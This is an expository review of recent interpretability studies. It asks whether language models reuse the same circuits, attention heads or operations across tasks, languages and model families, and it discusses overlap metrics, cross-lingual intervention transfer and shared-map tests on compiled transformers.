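Different models don't share attention heads, so researchers compare how their circuits are organised. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. In Qwen models of all the sizes studied, a small set of attention heads writes the relevant signal. In models from other families, the information appears much earlier and is spread over many components.

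This resembles the earlier findings on indirect objects in Pythia and GPT-2. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour does not imply a universal mechanism. Their result is good evidence against a common circuit, but it leaves open whether the families share an algorithm.

### Different circuits, same work

Two circuits in the same model can look different but perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* demonstrates this with a task that requires only copying. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, some other words, and then the start of the first sequence again, and has to supply the next word. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture. An automated search produced 75 circuits for five Pythia models.

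In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different word-frequency bands overlapped by 0.37 on average, but two circuits for the same band, found with different samples of words, overlapped by only 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model uses separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

To test whether the remaining differences matter, the researchers started with the connections that the search had found in all five conditions, then added those it had found for only one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Connections that seemed specific to rare words were nearly as useful for common ones, probably because the network has several routes for the same information. The search keeps enough of these routes for the task, and small differences in the input affect which ones it keeps.

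A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six networks, a separate check confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLPs. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The same procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks with clearly separated routes.

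*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a more meaningful task. Prompts describe either what a box contains or someone putting an object into it. The circuits for these two cases each include a group of attention heads. The two groups share very few heads, but swapping experiments suggest that both link objects to boxes.

### Same heads, different work

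The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about a small graph: whether there is an arrow from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. One instruction asked whether A leads to C through B, and another asked whether A leads to C directly. The researchers kept the facts the same and followed the same few heads under both instructions.

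They slightly shifted one head's output and measured the response later in the network. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, an early head influenced one later head more than twice as strongly under the second instruction as under the first. Its influence on another head changed from negative to slightly positive. Counting shared heads would miss these changes because the heads are the same under both instructions.

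In a second experiment, with Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the written instruction always asked about the first fact, but Mohapatra and Bassett altered an early hidden state so that the models answered about the second. Two later heads that had responded mainly to the first fact now responded mainly to the second. The relation between the two heads also changed. A rule for predicting the later head from the earlier one had 53.6% less error in Gemma, but only 5.0% less in Qwen, when it was fitted to the current condition rather than averaged over both conditions.

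Whether this counts as different work depends on the level of description. One could also describe the heads as performing the same operation on different inputs, always passing on whichever fact the task requires. To decide between these descriptions, researchers have to examine how the heads transform information, which a list of important heads does not show.

### Moving a feature between languages

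Learning an intervention in one language and applying it in another tests reuse more directly. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) does this in four models, with a total of fifteen languages. It covers three constructions: singular and plural verbs, "he" and "she" referring back to a name, and questions such as "I know what she saw", where "what" is the object of "saw".

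For verbs, they used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in the hidden state that controls number in one language. In English, replacing the value along this direction in "The man near the cabinet" with the value from "The men near the cabinet" should change the next word from "is" to "are". They then used the same direction in Italian sentences without retraining it. If the two languages share a representation of number, the swap should change "è" to "sono".

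In all four models and three constructions, these interventions had a stronger effect in other languages than in the controls. One control paired the original sentences with unrelated and ungrammatical continuations, and another applied the direction to a different construction. Unlike head overlap, this result shows that the same signal has the corresponding effect in both languages.

Transfer is also a useful check on the alignment map. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) argues, for a related experiment, that a direction that only fit its training examples would be unlikely to work on a new type of input. The check isn't conclusive, because an artificial connection like the one between a subject's gender and the verb could also transfer if the languages share both directions it joins.

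The effect was stronger between languages with more similar grammar at every sentence position that Boguraev and colleagues tested. Language family explained the pattern less well. The researchers could not separate grammar from other similarities, because languages with similar grammar also tend to share tokens and related words. But shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the interventions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

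These results fit the partial sharing that Gidi and colleagues found, but they concern a shared variable, not a complete procedure. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a singular, a plural and a separate form for exactly two things. A direction learned from English might partly transfer to Arabic, but it wouldn't show how the model handles the form for two.

### One map or two

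In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) compare whole steps of a computation. They identify an operation by how it transforms the network's state, regardless of which components carry it out. To decide whether two steps perform the same operation, they record the states before and after each step, then compare a single map fitted to both steps with a separate map fitted to each.

Suppose the first step turns 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 4 and 6. If the second step does the same, one map, "multiply by 2", describes both. If the second step gives 3, 6 and 9, the best single multiplier is 2.5, which is wrong for both steps. Two separate maps have more adjustable numbers and can always fit the original data at least as well as one, so the test is whether the single map predicts new examples as accurately as the separate maps do. The researchers also require the shared map to give the same result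 for the same input state at either step. Otherwise, a single map could contain two rules and apply a different one at each step.

The shared-map test was first tried on transformers compiled from known programs that reorder a sequence, for example by reversing or shifting it. The test set had 12 steps covering six different operations, which gives 66 pairs of steps to classify as same or different. The shared-map test classified all 66 correctly. Sharing a map added no error for pairs with the same operation and at least 0.27 for pairs with different operations. A classifier based on the overlap of attention heads got only 33 right.

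That score is worse than it sounds, because answering "different" every time would have been right for at least 54 of the 66 pairs. Three of the six operations occurred only once, so at most 12 pairs could have shared an operation. Head overlap was actively misleading in these networks. The experiment shows how badly head overlap can fail, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in language models, because the researchers deliberately included programs that reach the same operation by different routes.

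### A record looked up in another table

No one knows the true operations in a pretrained language model, so Chen and colleagues tested a specific hypothesis about them. The prompt contains a table of people, with fields such as job and city, and asks for one field of the first or last person. They hypothesized that the model first selects a record and then loads the requested field from it.

In the researchers' example, one prompt asks for the job of the first person in its table, Alice, and the answer is "doctor". A second prompt asks for Bob's city and has a different table, in which Alice is a lawyer in Lima. The researchers took the state that follows the selection in the first prompt, copied it into the second, and let the model continue. The model's answer depends on what the copied state carries.

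| Content of the copied state | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The first prompt's final answer | doctor |
| The chosen person and the requested field | lawyer |
| Only the chosen person | Lima |
| Nothing that affects the choice | Bob's city |

Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B gave the answer corresponding to "Lima" every time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 83.3% of the time. The copied state therefore specifies which record to read, while the second prompt supplies the field and the value. The state also contains more than the person's name. When two records had the same name, Qwen chose the right one 91.2% of the time with the copied reference and Gemma 96.3%, compared with about 50% for the name alone.

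This is evidence that the model families organise the computation in the same way, even though the three models carry out the steps in different layers. It is less specific than the evidence from the shared-map test on compiled transformers, because all three models choose a record and look up its field in separate steps but could still perform each step differently.

Chen and colleagues also combined operations they had identified in separate tasks. One combination looks up a sensor reading, adds a correction and compares the result with a threshold. They used other tasks to fit the connections between the operations, and kept those connections fixed. In Qwen, the combination got 81% of the answers right, compared with 33% when the model answered directly. Pointing the first operation at another sensor changed the answer as expected in 99% of cases.

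The operations can thus exchange values across tasks, but they need a learned translation. When the researchers copied states between tasks without one, none of the links worked. An external program runs each operation separately, so the experiment does not show that the model combines them this way on its own. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, it got every answer right.

### Usable and used

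An operation that works when researchers supply its input may play no part in the model's ordinary computation. To test for this, Chen and colleagues built pairs of compiled transformers that behave identically and hold the same intermediate state in the same place. The later layers of one network use that state, while those of the other use a duplicate stored elsewhere. Changing only the original state produced the intended result in 64 of 64 cases in the first network and in 0 of 64 in the second.

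Pretrained models don't come with a known duplicate, so the researchers tested Qwen and Gemma differently. They took pairs of prompts that differ in one place and have different answers, and swapped only the small part of the hidden state that their method had identified. The answer switched in 89–99% of cases. When they swapped everything except that part, it switched in at most 0.6%. They conclude that the models normally route the information through that part.

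This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. In the tiny network with a silent unit described earlier, swapping the sum of H1 and H2 changes the output from 1 to 5, although the network normally relies only on H3. Swapping everything except that sum sets H2 to −2 and H3 to 5, so the output is 2 × (−2) + 5 = 1, as before. The sum is therefore a misleading direction that passes both halves of the test. The results for Qwen and Gemma rule out a second route that could change the answer by itself, but they don't rule out a swap that works through a normally silent pathway. This doubt doesn't apply to the compiled transformers, because the researchers knew which copy each network reads.

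### How far templates carry

Nearly all of this evidence comes from prompts built on fixed templates. Templates keep corresponding words in the same positions, which makes it easier to copy states between runs, but they may also make the computation more uniform than it is in ordinary text. Gidi and colleagues explicitly asked for a conjugation and kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. In an ordinary sentence, the subject may be several words away from the verb, and there is no instruction to conjugate it.

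A model can use some of the same components for two tasks just because their answer formats are similar. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares symbolic and natural-language versions of a task and finds partial reuse, but warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting. Both versions require a yes or no, so the shared attention heads might help to produce the answer without helping to weigh the evidence.

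In the tables used by Chen and colleagues, every record has the same fields in the same order, so a reference to a record is a natural way to find a value. In a story that mentions Alice's move to Lima long after introducing her, a model might instead attach the city to Alice as it reads. Copying a reference from a table into such a story would test whether the same lookup operation works there.
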